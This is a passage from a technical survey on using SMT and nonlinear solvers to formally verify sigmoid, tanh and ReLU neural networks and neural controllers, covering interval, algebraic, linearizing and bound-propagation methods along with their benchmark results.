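Only the first constraint holds at this point. If only x changes, the first constraint requires x below 2 and the second requires x above 2.13, so no value of x satisfies both. Changing x and z together reaches (1.5, 0, 1.6), which does. When searching along lines fails, Ding and colleagues' solver, HELMS, searches planes such as this x-z plane, using MCSAT to solve the two-variable problem. If local search finds no solution, HELMS moves on to a full MCSAT search and finally to a version of CAD for strict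 inequalities, which skips cells with no volume, such as points on a curve. In one five-variable example, this version produces fewer than 100 cells, compared with about 2,000 for full CAD.

HELMS solved 2,242 of 2,260 problems within 60 seconds each, compared with 2,156 for Z3, 2,149 for Yices2, 2,103 for cvc5 and 1,773 for MathSAT5. Nearly all of its lead over Z3 comes from 100 random satisfiable problems with polynomials of degree 20 to 30, of which HELMS solved all and Z3 solved 17. On the other 2,160 problems, HELMS solved 2,142 and Z3 solved 2,139. HELMS accepts only strict inequalities, whereas a BMC formula for a network consists largely of equations.

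Gradient descent is another way to look for solutions. In *Using GPUs and LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems*, Brix, Walczak and colleagues (2026) turn the formula into a function that measures the total violation of its constraints, then use a graphics processor to reduce it from 10,000 random starting points at once. A language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes code that groups similar operations so that the processor can run them in parallel, but it does not choose where to search. Faulty code can waste time but can't produce a false SAT, because the tool checks every candidate, using Z3 where equations have to hold exactly.

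GANRA, a tool by Brix and colleagues, proved more than five times as many problems satisfiable on the Sturm-MBO benchmark as the previous best solver, in less than a twentieth of the time. The task in each problem is to determine whether one long polynomial can equal 0 for positive inputs. Gradient descent tends to overshoot an exact zero, so for this benchmark GANRA looks for one point where the polynomial is negative and another where it is positive. The polynomial is continuous, so it must be 0 somewhere between them. GANRA can never return UNSAT, so in bounded model checking a tool of this kind could find violations but couldn't prove their absence.

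### Replacing curves with lines

None of these polynomial methods handles exponentials or sines by itself. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, reduce such formulas to linear ones. MathSAT and cvc5 both use this approach, which works as follows:

1. Replace each nonlinear term with a fresh unknown, so that eʷ becomes a number E with no fixed connection to w.
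2. Add a few simple facts, for example that E is positive, that E is above 1 exactly when w is above 0, and that E is at least w + 1.
3. Give the result to a linear SMT solver. If it returns UNSAT, the original formula is UNSAT too, because the real exponential satisfies all of these facts.
4. If it returns SAT, compare E with the true value of eʷ. If E is wrong, add a line that excludes it and go back to step 3.

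The first step of the one-neuron network provides a small example. Earlier, a substitution turned "h₁ exceeds 0.65" into the question of whether E = eʷ can exceed 4.71 when w lies between −1 and 1. The linear solver might return w = 1 and E = 5. The true value is about 2.718, so this point lies above the curve. The exponential curves upwards, which means that a straight line joining two of its points (a secant) lies above it between them. The solver can therefore add the secant from w = 0 to w = 1:

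if 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, then E ≤ 1 + 1.719·w

The exact slope is e − 1, or 1.71828…, and the solver rounds it up to keep the line above the curve. Now E is at most 2.719 when w is between 0 and 1, and below 1 when w is negative. The next linear problem is UNSAT, which completes the proof.

If the false value lies below the curve, the solver adds a tangent instead. For w = 1 and E = 2.1, which satisfy the simple facts, it can add E ≥ 2.718·w.

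A secant is loosest near the middle of its range. At w = 0.5, the secant above allows E to reach 1.86, while the true value is 1.65, so a property with a smaller margin would need more lines. An interval solver that hasn't divided the same range allows any E from 1 to 2.718 at every point in it. Cimatti and colleagues see this as a main advantage of lines over intervals, since a few sloping pieces can follow a steep curve that would need many flat ones.

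Products get similar treatment. For any fixed a and b,

x·y − (b·x + a·y − a·b) = (x − a)·(y − b)

If x > a and y > b, or x < a and y < b, the right-hand side is positive, so x·y is larger than the linear expression in brackets. If x > a and y < b, or x < a and y > b, x·y is smaller. The solver sets a and b to the values the linear solver assigned to x and y. A tanh neuron needs both techniques, because Cimatti and colleagues' tool supports only exp and sin directly, and writing tanh with an exponential introduces a product.

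The choice of lines greatly affects speed. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026), in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, added secants for higher powers of integers. Their solver found x = −19, y = 35, z = −33 for the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 in about 20 seconds, while none of cvc5, MathSAT, Yices2 and Z3 solved it within three minutes.

Sine needs extra care because it curves upwards in some places and downwards in others. To choose between a tangent and a secant, the solver must determine where the angle lies relative to multiples of π, but it can't store π exactly. Cimatti and colleagues therefore treat π as an unknown between 333/106 and 355/113, and relate every angle to an equivalent one between −π and π.

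Proving SAT is harder than proving UNSAT. If w is a nonzero rational number, eʷ is irrational, so the linear solver's rational value for E is never exactly right. The tool instead calculates a narrow range that contains eʷ and checks whether the formula holds for every value in that range. If it does, the formula is SAT, even though the tool can't write the solution exactly. This works for inequalities with some slack but not for an equation such as eʷ = 2, which can't hold for every value in a range. An unrolled network uses equations to pass each neuron's output to the next neuron, so this check is likely to miss many real violations.

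Cimatti and colleagues tested the method on 887 bounded model checking problems, mostly from systems that combine continuous motion with discrete modes. MathSAT proved 553 UNSAT and 72 SAT, while dReal proved 392 UNSAT. iSAT3 requires bounds on every variable, so they also ran a version of the problems with bounded variables. On that version, MathSAT proved 556 problems UNSAT, iSAT3 470 and dReal 403.

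### Replacing curves with polynomials

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues' solver, Yices-TRA (short for "transcendental real arithmetic"), appeared in June 2026. It replaces only exponentials and sines with unknowns, and MCSAT then works on the remaining polynomial formula.

In the example above, MCSAT might also choose w = 1 and E = 5. Once every variable in an original constraint has a value, Yices-TRA uses interval arithmetic to calculate what the constraint's expression is really worth, to within a tolerance δ. There are three possible results:

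- The range shows that the constraint is true, and the search continues.
- The range shows that the constraint is false. The solver adds a lemma that excludes the false value.
- The range is too close to 0 to tell. The solver marks the constraint as true within δ and continues.

Here e¹ − 4.71 is about −1.99, so the constraint E > 4.71 is false and the solver needs a lemma. The most basic lemma is that if w lies in a tiny range around 1, then E lies in a tiny range around 2.718. This rules out very little, so for exponentials and sines Yices-TRA uses polynomials that follow the curve over a wider range.

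Taylor polynomials bound the exponential from below. For example, 1 + w + w²/2 + w³/6 never exceeds eʷ. No polynomial can stay above eʷ for all w, because the exponential eventually outgrows every polynomial. For upper bounds, Yices-TRA therefore uses Padé approximants, which are ratios of two polynomials. One of the simplest is

eʷ ≤ (2 + w)/(2 − w), for w from 0 up to but not including 2

When w is at most 1, the bound E ≤ (2 + w)/(2 − w) limits E to 3, so E can't exceed 4.71. With a similar bound for negative w, the answer is UNSAT. Multiplying out the fraction gives E·(2 − w) ≤ 2 + w, which MCSAT can handle because it is a polynomial constraint.

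Yices-TRA returns SAT if every clause contains a constraint that is definitely true, and delta-sat if some clause depends on one that is only true within δ. It never loosens a purely polynomial constraint, whereas dReal loosens every kind. For a closed loop with a polynomial plant, the plant's equations would stay exact. The equations of tanh neurons contain exponentials, so the errors from loosening them could still accumulate from step to step. In a second mode, the solver halves δ and restarts whenever it would have returned delta-sat, keeping all its lemmas. This mode returns only SAT or UNSAT, but it may run forever.

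### How often delta-sat is a false alarm

To compare solvers, Gallego-Hernández and colleagues used the 2,512 problems from Cimatti and colleagues' work, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The set contains the 887 bounded model checking problems, 681 mathematical inequalities and 944 problems distributed with dReal. With δ = 0.001, the results were:

| Solver | SAT | UNSAT | Delta-sat | No answer |
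|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yices-TRA | 101 | 954 | 230 | 1,227 |
| dReal | never returned | 643 | 558 | 1,311 |

Yices-TRA solved 218 problems that MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal all left undecided. On UNSAT problems, MathSAT was far behind Yices-TRA in the first ten seconds but ended only 44 problems behind. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues suggest that linear lemmas approximate a curve more slowly than polynomial ones but may scale better. If so, Yices-TRA's advantage could shrink or reverse on large formulas.

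Yices-TRA proved UNSAT for 226 of the 558 problems that dReal called delta-sat, so at least 40% of dReal's delta-sat answers were for formulas with no solution. These answers aren't errors, but an engineer who read them as bugs would have been wrong. Reducing δ to one billionth made little difference to dReal's results.

The rate of false alarms varies with the type of problem. In Cimatti and colleagues' tests with an older version of dReal, all 316 delta-sat answers on the mathematical inequalities were false alarms, because every problem in that group is UNSAT. dReal also returned delta-sat on 281 bounded model checking problems. Other solvers proved 67 of these SAT and 23 UNSAT, and left 191 undecided. A delta-sat answer from bounded model checking may therefore be better evidence of a real violation than the overall figure suggests.

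The ranking of these solvers could be quite different on unrolled networks, because this collection was not assembled to test neural network verification. Its bounded model checking problems have tens of real variables, while the LSTM example in the third section has 10,000 curved functions. *Towards an Automated Reasoning Tool for Complexity Analysis of Automated Reasoners* (Rustenholz, Hermenegildo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early use of Yices-TRA to check bounds on the running time of algorithms.

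### The three families compared

| Family | Definite answers | Treats exactly | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (iSAT3, dReal) | UNSAT; iSAT3 sometimes SAT | No real-valued constraints in general, but UNSAT is still a proof | Returns a candidate or delta-sat, or divides too many boxes |
| Algebraic (Z3, Yices2, SMT-RAT) | SAT and UNSAT | All polynomial constraints | Runs out of time as variables and degrees increase |
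| Algebraic with added lemmas (Yices-TRA) | SAT and UNSAT | Polynomial constraints, but not exponentials or sines | Returns delta-sat or runs out of time |
| Linearizing (MathSAT, cvc5) | UNSAT, sometimes SAT | Linear constraints | Keeps adding lines without reaching an answer |

In principle, an algebraic solver is therefore enough for a ReLU controller with a polynomial plant, but sigmoid or tanh neurons require one of the other approaches.

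UNSAT means the same thing from every solver in the table, so an engineer can run several at once and accept the first proof. This can help because the solvers succeed on different problems. In Cimatti and colleagues' tests, MathSAT solved 906 of the 2,512 problems, more than any other solver, but the solvers between them solved 1,353.

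## What have nonlinear solvers verified about neural networks?

Nonlinear solvers have proved properties of sigmoid and tanh networks, ranging from a robot-arm model with three hidden neurons in 2010 to digit classifiers with hundreds of neurons in 2022. Most of these proofs cover a single pass through a feedforward network. In 2015, researchers analyzed a neural controller over many time steps, but the solver could not handle more than three steps until they wrote the formula differently.

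### A robot arm with three hidden neurons

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella checked a network that predicts the position of a robot arm. They knew of no earlier work on formally verifying a machine-learned function of this kind.

The arm is a PUMA 500, an industrial model with six joints. The network takes the six joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It has three sigmoid neurons in its hidden layer and one output neuron. Ehlers later gave the size of the networks in this work as six nodes. Pulina and Tacchella trained the network on 141 simulated examples, all with the tip within 0.35 metres of the centre. The network's typical error on new examples was 0.024 metres. They wanted to verify that its prediction stays within a given range for every allowed combination of joint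 angles.

Pulina and Tacchella used HySAT, the first implementation of the iSAT algorithm. They expected reasoning about the exact sigmoid to take too much computation for realistic networks, so they enclosed the curve in boxes, as in the first section. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over a distance p. A box of width p and height p/4 therefore contains the curve across that width if the box's lower left corner is on the curve.

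Their tool, NeVer, starts with p = 0.5 and repeats these steps:

1. Ask HySAT whether the boxed version of the network can leave the given range.
2. If the answer is UNSAT, report that the network is safe.
3. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the inputs that HySAT returns and run the real network on it. If the output leaves the range, report that the network is unsafe.
4. If it doesn't, the alarm was false. Divide p by 1.1 and start again.

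| Range for the prediction (metres) | Result | Rounds | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 to 0.35 | Unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.45 to 0.45 | Unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| −0.55 to 0.55 | Unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | Safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | Safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.65 to 0.65 | Safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The tightest range that NeVer proved is 64% wider than the range of the training data. For the range of ±0.55, NeVer found joint angles at which the real network predicts a value outside that range, so the extra width isn't caused by loose boxes. Some predictions are at least 20 centimetres beyond anything in the training data, which the average error did not show.

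Starting with narrow boxes would have wasted computing time, because the widest boxes were enough to prove the property. For the range of ±0.65, HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Its internal formula grew from 599 variables to 50,774, even though the network had only three hidden neurons.

Sometimes narrow boxes are unavoidable, though. In the one-neuron network, h can't exceed 0.65 within two steps, because its largest value is 0.624. Suppose we cover tanh with boxes whose edges are at multiples of their width, and use the curve's exact height at each edge:

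| Box width | Upper limit on h₁ | Upper limit on h₂ | "h exceeds 0.65" within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.762 | not needed | False alarm at step 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.664 | False alarm at step 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.478 | 0.629 | UNSAT |

At a width of 0.02, the solver has 51 boxes to consider for the first tanh and 74 for the second. In the fourth section, interval contraction on the exact curve proved the same result without splitting into cases.

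Pulina and Tacchella also used false alarms to retrain the network. The first false alarm for ±0.575 was an input for which the network predicted 0.484 metres, while the simulator gave 0.17. They added this input to the training data with the simulator's answer and retrained the network, and NeVer could then prove a range of ±0.4. After they did the same with a second false alarm, it could prove ±0.355. As a control, they added one randomly chosen input instead, and the best range in ten attempts was ±0.47. When they used the network's own prediction as the answer, which requires no simulator, the provable range fell less, to ±0.45. In some cases, NeVer could no longer prove a range after retraining that it had proved before.

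### A pole balanced on a cart

In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a controller in a closed loop. Their example was the cart-pole system, a standard test in control and machine learning, in which a cart moves left and right along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. In their version, the pole starts nearly upright, and the cart has to reach a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall.

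Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers takes these numbers as input and outputs the force on the cart. According to Ehlers, the network has 26 nodes, which is tiny even by 2015 standards.

The plant makes up more of the formula than the network does. Differential equations with sines, cosines and friction describe how the cart and pole move, but iSAT3 doesn't accept differential equations, so Scheibler and colleagues translated the program that had simulated the system during training. This program advances the system 20 milliseconds at a time with a Runge-Kutta method, which estimates the next state from the rates of change at several points along the way. Each 20-millisecond step consists of ten smaller steps, each of which calculates the accelerations four times. One step of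 the BMC formula therefore contains 40 copies of the acceleration equations and has over 400 constraints in total. Any result applies to this simulation and not directly to a physical cart.

The experiments covered two properties, with a limit of 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per run. The "simple" property concerns which states the system can reach from a given range of starting states, so the solver mostly works forwards. The "complex" property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which requires a lot of backward reasoning from outputs to inputs.

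With this plain translation, iSAT3 solved the simple property for three steps (0.06 seconds of motion) in 660 seconds and timed out at four. It solved the complex property for two steps and timed out at three.

Scheibler and colleagues traced the slowness to two features of interval solving described in the fourth section. iSAT3 ignores small improvements to a range, and these add up over a chain of hundreds of constraints. It also tends to update variables in a bad order for this formula, so it repeats many calculations.

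Both problems come from the intermediate results. Only five quantities per step matter for the property, namely the four state variables and the force. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added five built-in functions to iSAT3, one for each of these quantities. The solver now passes a range for each input to such a function and gets back a range for the result, without any variables for the calculation in between. These are the solving times in seconds:

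| Steps | Simple, plain | Simple, built-in | Complex, plain | Complex, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.34 | 6.06 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 95.1 | 0.36 | 78.0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 660 | 0.40 | over 900 | 0.98 |
| 4 | over 900 | 0.43 | over 900 | 2.88 |
| 5 | over 900 | 0.47 | over 900 | 3.80 |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.70 | over 900 | 1.74 |
| 100 | out of memory | 5.94 | not tested | not tested |
| 500 | out of memory | 75.3 | not tested | not tested |

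iSAT3 checked three steps of the simple property about 1,650 times faster with the built-in functions. The number of internal variables, which include the limits it stores as it runs, fell from 187,804 to 361.

Scheibler and colleagues used 128-bit precision for 100 steps and 1,024-bit precision for 500 to keep outward rounding from widening the ranges too much on long runs.

The 500-step result is for the simple property. It covers ten seconds of motion, which seems a useful length for a balancing task, but the solver mostly pushes ranges forward step by step. This resembles a simulation with ranges in place of numbers, and the solving time should grow only modestly with each step. The complex property is closer to a real safety check, but it was tested only up to ten steps, or 0.2 seconds of motion. Its solving times are also erratic, rising to 3.80 seconds at five steps and falling to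 1.74 at ten, so they can't be extrapolated with confidence.

Scheibler and colleagues concluded that they had not solved the safety problem, because iSAT3 could still handle only very basic safety properties and rather short horizons. The built-in functions remove the intermediate variables, but they don't make it any easier to infer the network's inputs from its output. The network contains nested exponentials, and many different inputs can produce the same force, so knowing the output may do little to narrow down the input. For future work, they suggested better rules for choosing which range to divide, and methods based on Lyapunov functions, which can establish stability without unrolling.

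Their results also measure speed more than safety, because they list how long each run took but not whether it ended with SAT, UNSAT or a candidate solution.

### Sixteen networks for braking a train

Grundt and colleagues returned to iSAT in 2022 with larger networks but no time steps. Their networks decide whether a train should make an emergency stop, in a simplified version of the European Train Control System. The train ahead is standing still. The train behind can slow down by at most 0.7 metres per second squared, and it has to stop at least 400 metres short of the other. At speed v, it needs a distance of

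v²/(2 × 0.7) + 400 metres

At 50 metres per second this is about 2,186 metres. The correct advice is to brake if the gap is smaller.

Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks on 200,000 generated examples. Each network receives the speed and the positions of the two trains, and has two outputs, one for braking and one against. The networks have two to five hidden layers with 12, 25, 50 or 100 sigmoid neurons each, so the smallest has 24 hidden neurons and the largest 500.

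They compared three ways of writing the sigmoid y = σ(x):

- The dedicated encoding uses the sigmoid contractor from the fourth section, a single operation per neuron.
- The composed encoding builds the sigmoid from operations that iSAT already has.
- The piecewise encoding uses boxes, following Pulina and Tacchella. Each neuron has 32 boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, plus one box at either end for everything beyond.

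In the first round of tests, they asked whether each network ever fails to advise braking, in four kinds of situation. In three of these, not braking is sometimes or always right, so one would expect the solver to find a "violation". In the fourth, both trains are on the same 800-metre stretch of track and the one behind is moving at more than 25 metres per second. It then needs at least 846 metres, so the network should always advise braking. With 16 networks and four situations, each encoding had 64 runs of up to four hours:

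| Encoding | Runs finished | Total running time | Networks proved in the fourth situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days | 2 |
| Composed | 32 | 5.74 days | 2 |
| Piecewise | 26 | 7.14 days | 0 |

Most of the finished runs did not prove safety. The two networks that iSAT proved safe each have two hidden layers, with 25 neurons per layer in one network and 50 in the other. With boxes, iSAT returned only a candidate solution for one of them and ran out of time on the other. The piecewise encoding was roughly ten times slower than the dedicated encoding on many runs, but much faster on a few.

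Grundt and colleagues also found an unrelated bottleneck in how iSAT stored sums. A neuron sums many weighted inputs, and iSAT stored each sum as a chain, adding one term at a time. The time iSAT spent preparing the formula grew exponentially with the number of terms. They changed iSAT to group the terms evenly, so that (a + b) + (c + d) replaced ((a + b) + c) + d. This also sped up the search, for reasons they didn't fully understand.

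They then used the improved solver for a stricter test, without the piecewise encoding. The train behind is within 400 metres of the train ahead and moves at between 20 and 80 metres per second, so the network must always advise braking. The dedicated encoding finished on eight of the 16 networks within four hours and proved six of them safe. The composed encoding finished on only four and proved two safe.

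Grundt and colleagues regarded this test as more severe because every success requires ruling out all violations. In another respect, it is easier than the 800-metre situation. A train moving at 20 metres per second needs 686 metres, so every case is at least 286 metres from the point where braking stops being necessary, compared with 46 metres before. This wider margin and the improved solver could help explain why iSAT proved six networks here and only two in the earlier test.

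Size alone didn't determine which networks iSAT could verify. With the dedicated encoding, it verified a network with four layers of 50 neurons, but not the one with four layers of 12. This may be because the smaller network gives wrong advice for some inputs.

### Digits and the limits of a better contractor

The last test used two networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. For each of 20 images, Grundt and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 1% of its full range, and asked whether some wrong digit could score at least as high as the right one. They checked each of the nine wrong digits separately, for 180 checks per network and 360 in total.

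The dedicated encoding proved 119 of these and the composed one 118. All the other runs reached the four-hour limit, so neither encoding found a counterexample. Each proof excludes one wrong digit for one image, and an image is secure only when all nine wrong digits have been excluded. The proofs were split almost evenly between the two networks, though one is twice the size of the other.

Grundt and colleagues leave open why the dedicated contractor helped with trains but not with digits. One possible reason is the number of weights per sigmoid. The smaller digit network has about 386,000 weights and 588 hidden sigmoids, or more than 600 weights per sigmoid, compared with about 80 in the largest train network. Handling sigmoids faster makes little difference when the solver spends most of its time on weighted sums.

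### What makes an encoding fast

The biggest improvement in these experiments came from giving the solver fewer intermediate variables. Scheibler and colleagues replaced hundreds of constraints per step with five functions and gained a factor of more than a thousand. Grundt and colleagues replaced only a few operations per neuron with one, and the gain was correspondingly small.

Hiding variables also has a drawback, because an interval solver can divide only the ranges of variables it has. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the extra variables in the composed encoding sometimes give the solver useful ranges to divide, which might also explain why the two encodings performed about equally on digits. They recommend writing a dedicated contractor only for activation functions that occur often, because the composed encoding works immediately for a wide variety of functions.

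Built-in functions also have to be correct, since a range that is slightly too narrow could cause a false UNSAT. Scheibler and colleagues' functions for the cart-pole system can't be reused for a different plant, so each new system needs new code that someone has to check.

Using boxes removes the exponential but adds cases to the search. With 34 boxes per neuron, the largest train network has 17,000 boxes, and the SAT part of the search has to choose a box for every neuron's input. Grundt and colleagues think this Boolean complexity made the piecewise encoding slow, though they did not test the idea. Their explanation is consistent with HySAT needing 27 hours for three neurons with very narrow boxes.

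This result is consistent with the success of linear pieces in Marabou and MathSAT, because those solvers use sloping lines and add them only where they are needed. The piecewise encoding in iSAT covered the whole curve with flat boxes of a fixed width, most of which were irrelevant to the property.

### Where nonlinear solvers stand now

More recent work has mostly used nonlinear solvers to check networks that serve as safety certificates. Such a network assigns every state of a system a number whose sign marks out a region that the system can always stay inside. The solver has to confirm that the network has this property.

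Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, tested dReal on certificates of this kind with tanh neurons. The condition involves the slope of the network as well as its output, which makes the formula harder than a check of the output alone. They compared dReal with their own method, which encloses the network and the system's equations between linear bounds and divides the states into smaller regions where the bounds are too loose. Both methods received identically trained networks, each for a different system:

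| Hidden neurons per layer | dReal | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 635 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 1,820 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| 64, 64 | out of time | 25 seconds |
| 128, 256, 128 | out of time | 145 seconds |

dReal thus proved two certificates with 128 hidden neurons each, and the linear bounds did the same more than 300 times faster. The bounding method can also process many regions at once on a graphics card, which accounts for some of the difference. The third network has the same layers as the first two, so the system and the shape of the certificate matter as well as the number of neurons.

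These networks are larger than the 26-node controller of 2015, but the comparison makes dReal look better than it should. Checking a certificate requires no unrolling, so the formula contains one copy of the network however long the system runs.

Researchers still use SMT solvers to check certificates, even though the solvers are slow. According to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), their use for proving stability has grown in recent years, and dReal is one of the representative tools. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), a solver checks a proposed certificate, and the training procedure uses any counterexample it finds to produce a new candidate. Pulina and Tacchella's earlier method of retraining on false alarms was similar. A slow but exact solver can be worthwhile here because the designers choose the certificate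 network and can keep it small.

*SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) describes an open-source tool that builds a model from measurements of a system and then uses SMT solvers to explore and optimize it. The model can be a neural network, a polynomial or a set of decision trees. Intel has used the tool to analyze and optimize hardware designs at the analog level, where voltages vary continuously.

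It is unclear whether the newest general solvers would change these results. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues tested Yices-TRA only on general problems. Yices-TRA has no built-in tanh or sigmoid, so a user would have to write each neuron in composed form, which adds variables. Running it on the four certificates above would be a simple way to measure the effect.

Specialized tools have kept the search methods of SMT solvers and replaced the arithmetic solver. NeuralSAT, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), combines CDCL(T)-style clause learning with a theory solver that works on approximations of the network. It entered every benchmark in the competition's regular track without tuning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound on the same kind of problem as the cart-pole experiment, in which a neural controller runs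 a nonlinear system for a fixed number of time steps and each step has a set of unsafe states.

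## What limits network size and horizon, and which methods go further?

Each extra neuron or time step adds only a few constraints to a BMC formula, but solving time can grow much faster than the formula. Several effects cause this. Some methods handle larger networks or longer horizons than general nonlinear solvers can, usually by controlling one or two of these effects.

### Why the work grows

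Ten ReLUs unrolled over 20 steps become 200, which can be active or inactive in up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations. A solver only has to split the unstable ones, whose input can be either positive or negative within the current ranges, and these can be rare. *Closing the Loop* describes a controller for a simple car model with 500 ReLUs, of which only seven were unstable in a first pass over the problem. But that check started from a very small set of states. A larger starting set and ranges that widen over time both make more neurons unstable.

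Ranges often widen because of the dependency problem from the fourth section, which makes interval arithmetic give x − x a range of −1 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. In a closed loop this can happen at every step, because the controller's action depends on the state it is correcting. Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u, the controller sets u = −x, and x starts between 0 and 1. The true state is 0 after one step and stays there, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 after one step, −2 to 2 after two, and −512 to 512 after ten.

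The shape of the box also adds error, through what is known as the wrapping effect. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, starting from an upright square one unit wide. After one step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 units wide. If a tool keeps only that box and rotates it again, the next box is 2 units wide. After ten steps the box is 32 units wide, while the true set is still a square with sides of one unit.

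Dividing ranges can fix all of these problems, but the number of pieces grows with the number of variables. A recurrent network that receives one number per step has 20 inputs over 20 steps, and halving each input's range once produces about a million pieces.

### Lines instead of ranges

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs, layer by layer. The simplest form uses intervals. A stronger form encloses each activation function between two straight lines, which makes the bounds linear expressions in the network's inputs and preserves some of the dependencies between variables.

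The one-neuron network can show the difference. Suppose the property limits how much the memory can rise from step 1 to step 2, so that h₂ − h₁ may not exceed 0.8. The two values are

h₁ = tanh(x₀)
h₂ = tanh(0.5·h₁ + x₁)

Interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≥ −0.462 and h₂ ≤ 0.624, so its upper bound on h₂ − h₁ is 1.086. That bound combines the largest h₂ with the smallest h₁, but h₂ can only be that large if h₁ is large too.

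For both neurons, the number z that enters tanh lies between −0.731 and 0.731. In that range,

0.8·z − 0.063 ≤ tanh z ≤ 0.8·z + 0.063

A linear verifier can start from h₂ − h₁ and work backwards:

1. Since h₂ has a positive coefficient, replace it with its upper line. This gives h₂ − h₁ ≤ 0.8·(0.5·h₁ + x₁) + 0.063 − h₁, which simplifies to −0.6·h₁ + 0.8·x₁ + 0.063.
2. Now h₁ has a negative coefficient, so replace it with its lower line. This gives h₂ − h₁ ≤ −0.48·x₀ + 0.8·x₁ + 0.101.
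3. Only inputs are left. The expression is largest at x₀ = −0.5 and x₁ = 0.5, where it equals 0.741.

The property holds because the upper bound, 0.741, is below 0.8. The true maximum is about 0.725, so the lines overestimate it by only about 0.016. For a large network, each replacement is mostly a matrix multiplication, which computers do quickly.

Linear bounds also avoid the wrapping effect in the example above. The ten 45-degree turns combine into a single linear expression, equivalent to one 90-degree turn, so the box at step 10 is exactly one unit wide.

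If the limit were 0.73 instead of 0.8, the bound of 0.741 would be too loose. Branch and bound handles this by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. Here it is enough to cut the range of x₁ at 0. When x₁ is positive, the number entering the second tanh is at least −0.231, and a steeper line now fits above the curve:

tanh z ≤ 0.93·z + 0.013

With this line, the same three steps give a bound of 0.726. When x₁ is negative, the old lines already give 0.341. Both bounds are below 0.73, which completes the proof.

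An interval solver can also prove this limit because it works in both directions, but it has to contract the ranges of h₁ and h₂ against each other six times before one of them is empty. Lines need only one backward pass per part, and a computer can process many parts at once.

### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for control systems. The user describes a function F as a graph of basic operations, which can include a controller, a plant and a safety certificate, and the verifier tries to prove that F is positive everywhere in a box of inputs. It computes a linear lower bound on F and finds the smallest value of that bound over the box. If that value isn't positive, it splits the box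 and tries again. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once.

The α and β in the name refer to two ways of tightening the bounds. Many lines lie below a ReLU, and each gives a valid bound. The verifier treats their slopes, α, as adjustable and uses gradient methods to make the final bound as tight as possible.

The β's are useful after a split. Suppose the verifier splits a neuron and, in one branch, its input z is at least 0. Ordinary bound propagation can't make full use of this fact, because it bounds each neuron separately and has no way of restricting the network's inputs to those that make z positive. But within the branch, for any β ≥ 0,

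F ≥ F − β·z

A lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on F, and a well-chosen β makes it tighter than the original bound. The verifier adjusts all the α's and β's together.

Most early work on branch and bound for neural networks covered only ReLU and similar functions, which have an obvious place to split. Splitting a ReLU's input range at 0 leaves two straight pieces and removes the approximation error. A tanh neuron is still curved on both sides of any split, and the best place to split depends on the range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such functions. Its framework, GenBaB, calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table that the verifier looks up during the search.

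To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB quickly estimates how much each split would help by reusing linear bounds that connect each candidate directly to the network's input. Recomputing all the bounds for every candidate would take too long. Shi and colleagues also applied GenBaB to AC optimal power flow, an electricity grid problem whose equations are nonlinear even without a neural network.

GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, in 2023 and 2024. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended one. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, which makes comparisons between tools that use GPUs and tools that don't fairer. Teams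 must also commit to their settings before they see the final test problems.

Li and colleagues argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs and parallel computing. Hardware is probably only part of the reason, because dReal and the method based on linear bounds also enclosed the network differently in the previous section's comparison on safety certificates. No experiment described so far separates the effect of hardware from the effect of the enclosure method.

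### The closed loop as one graph

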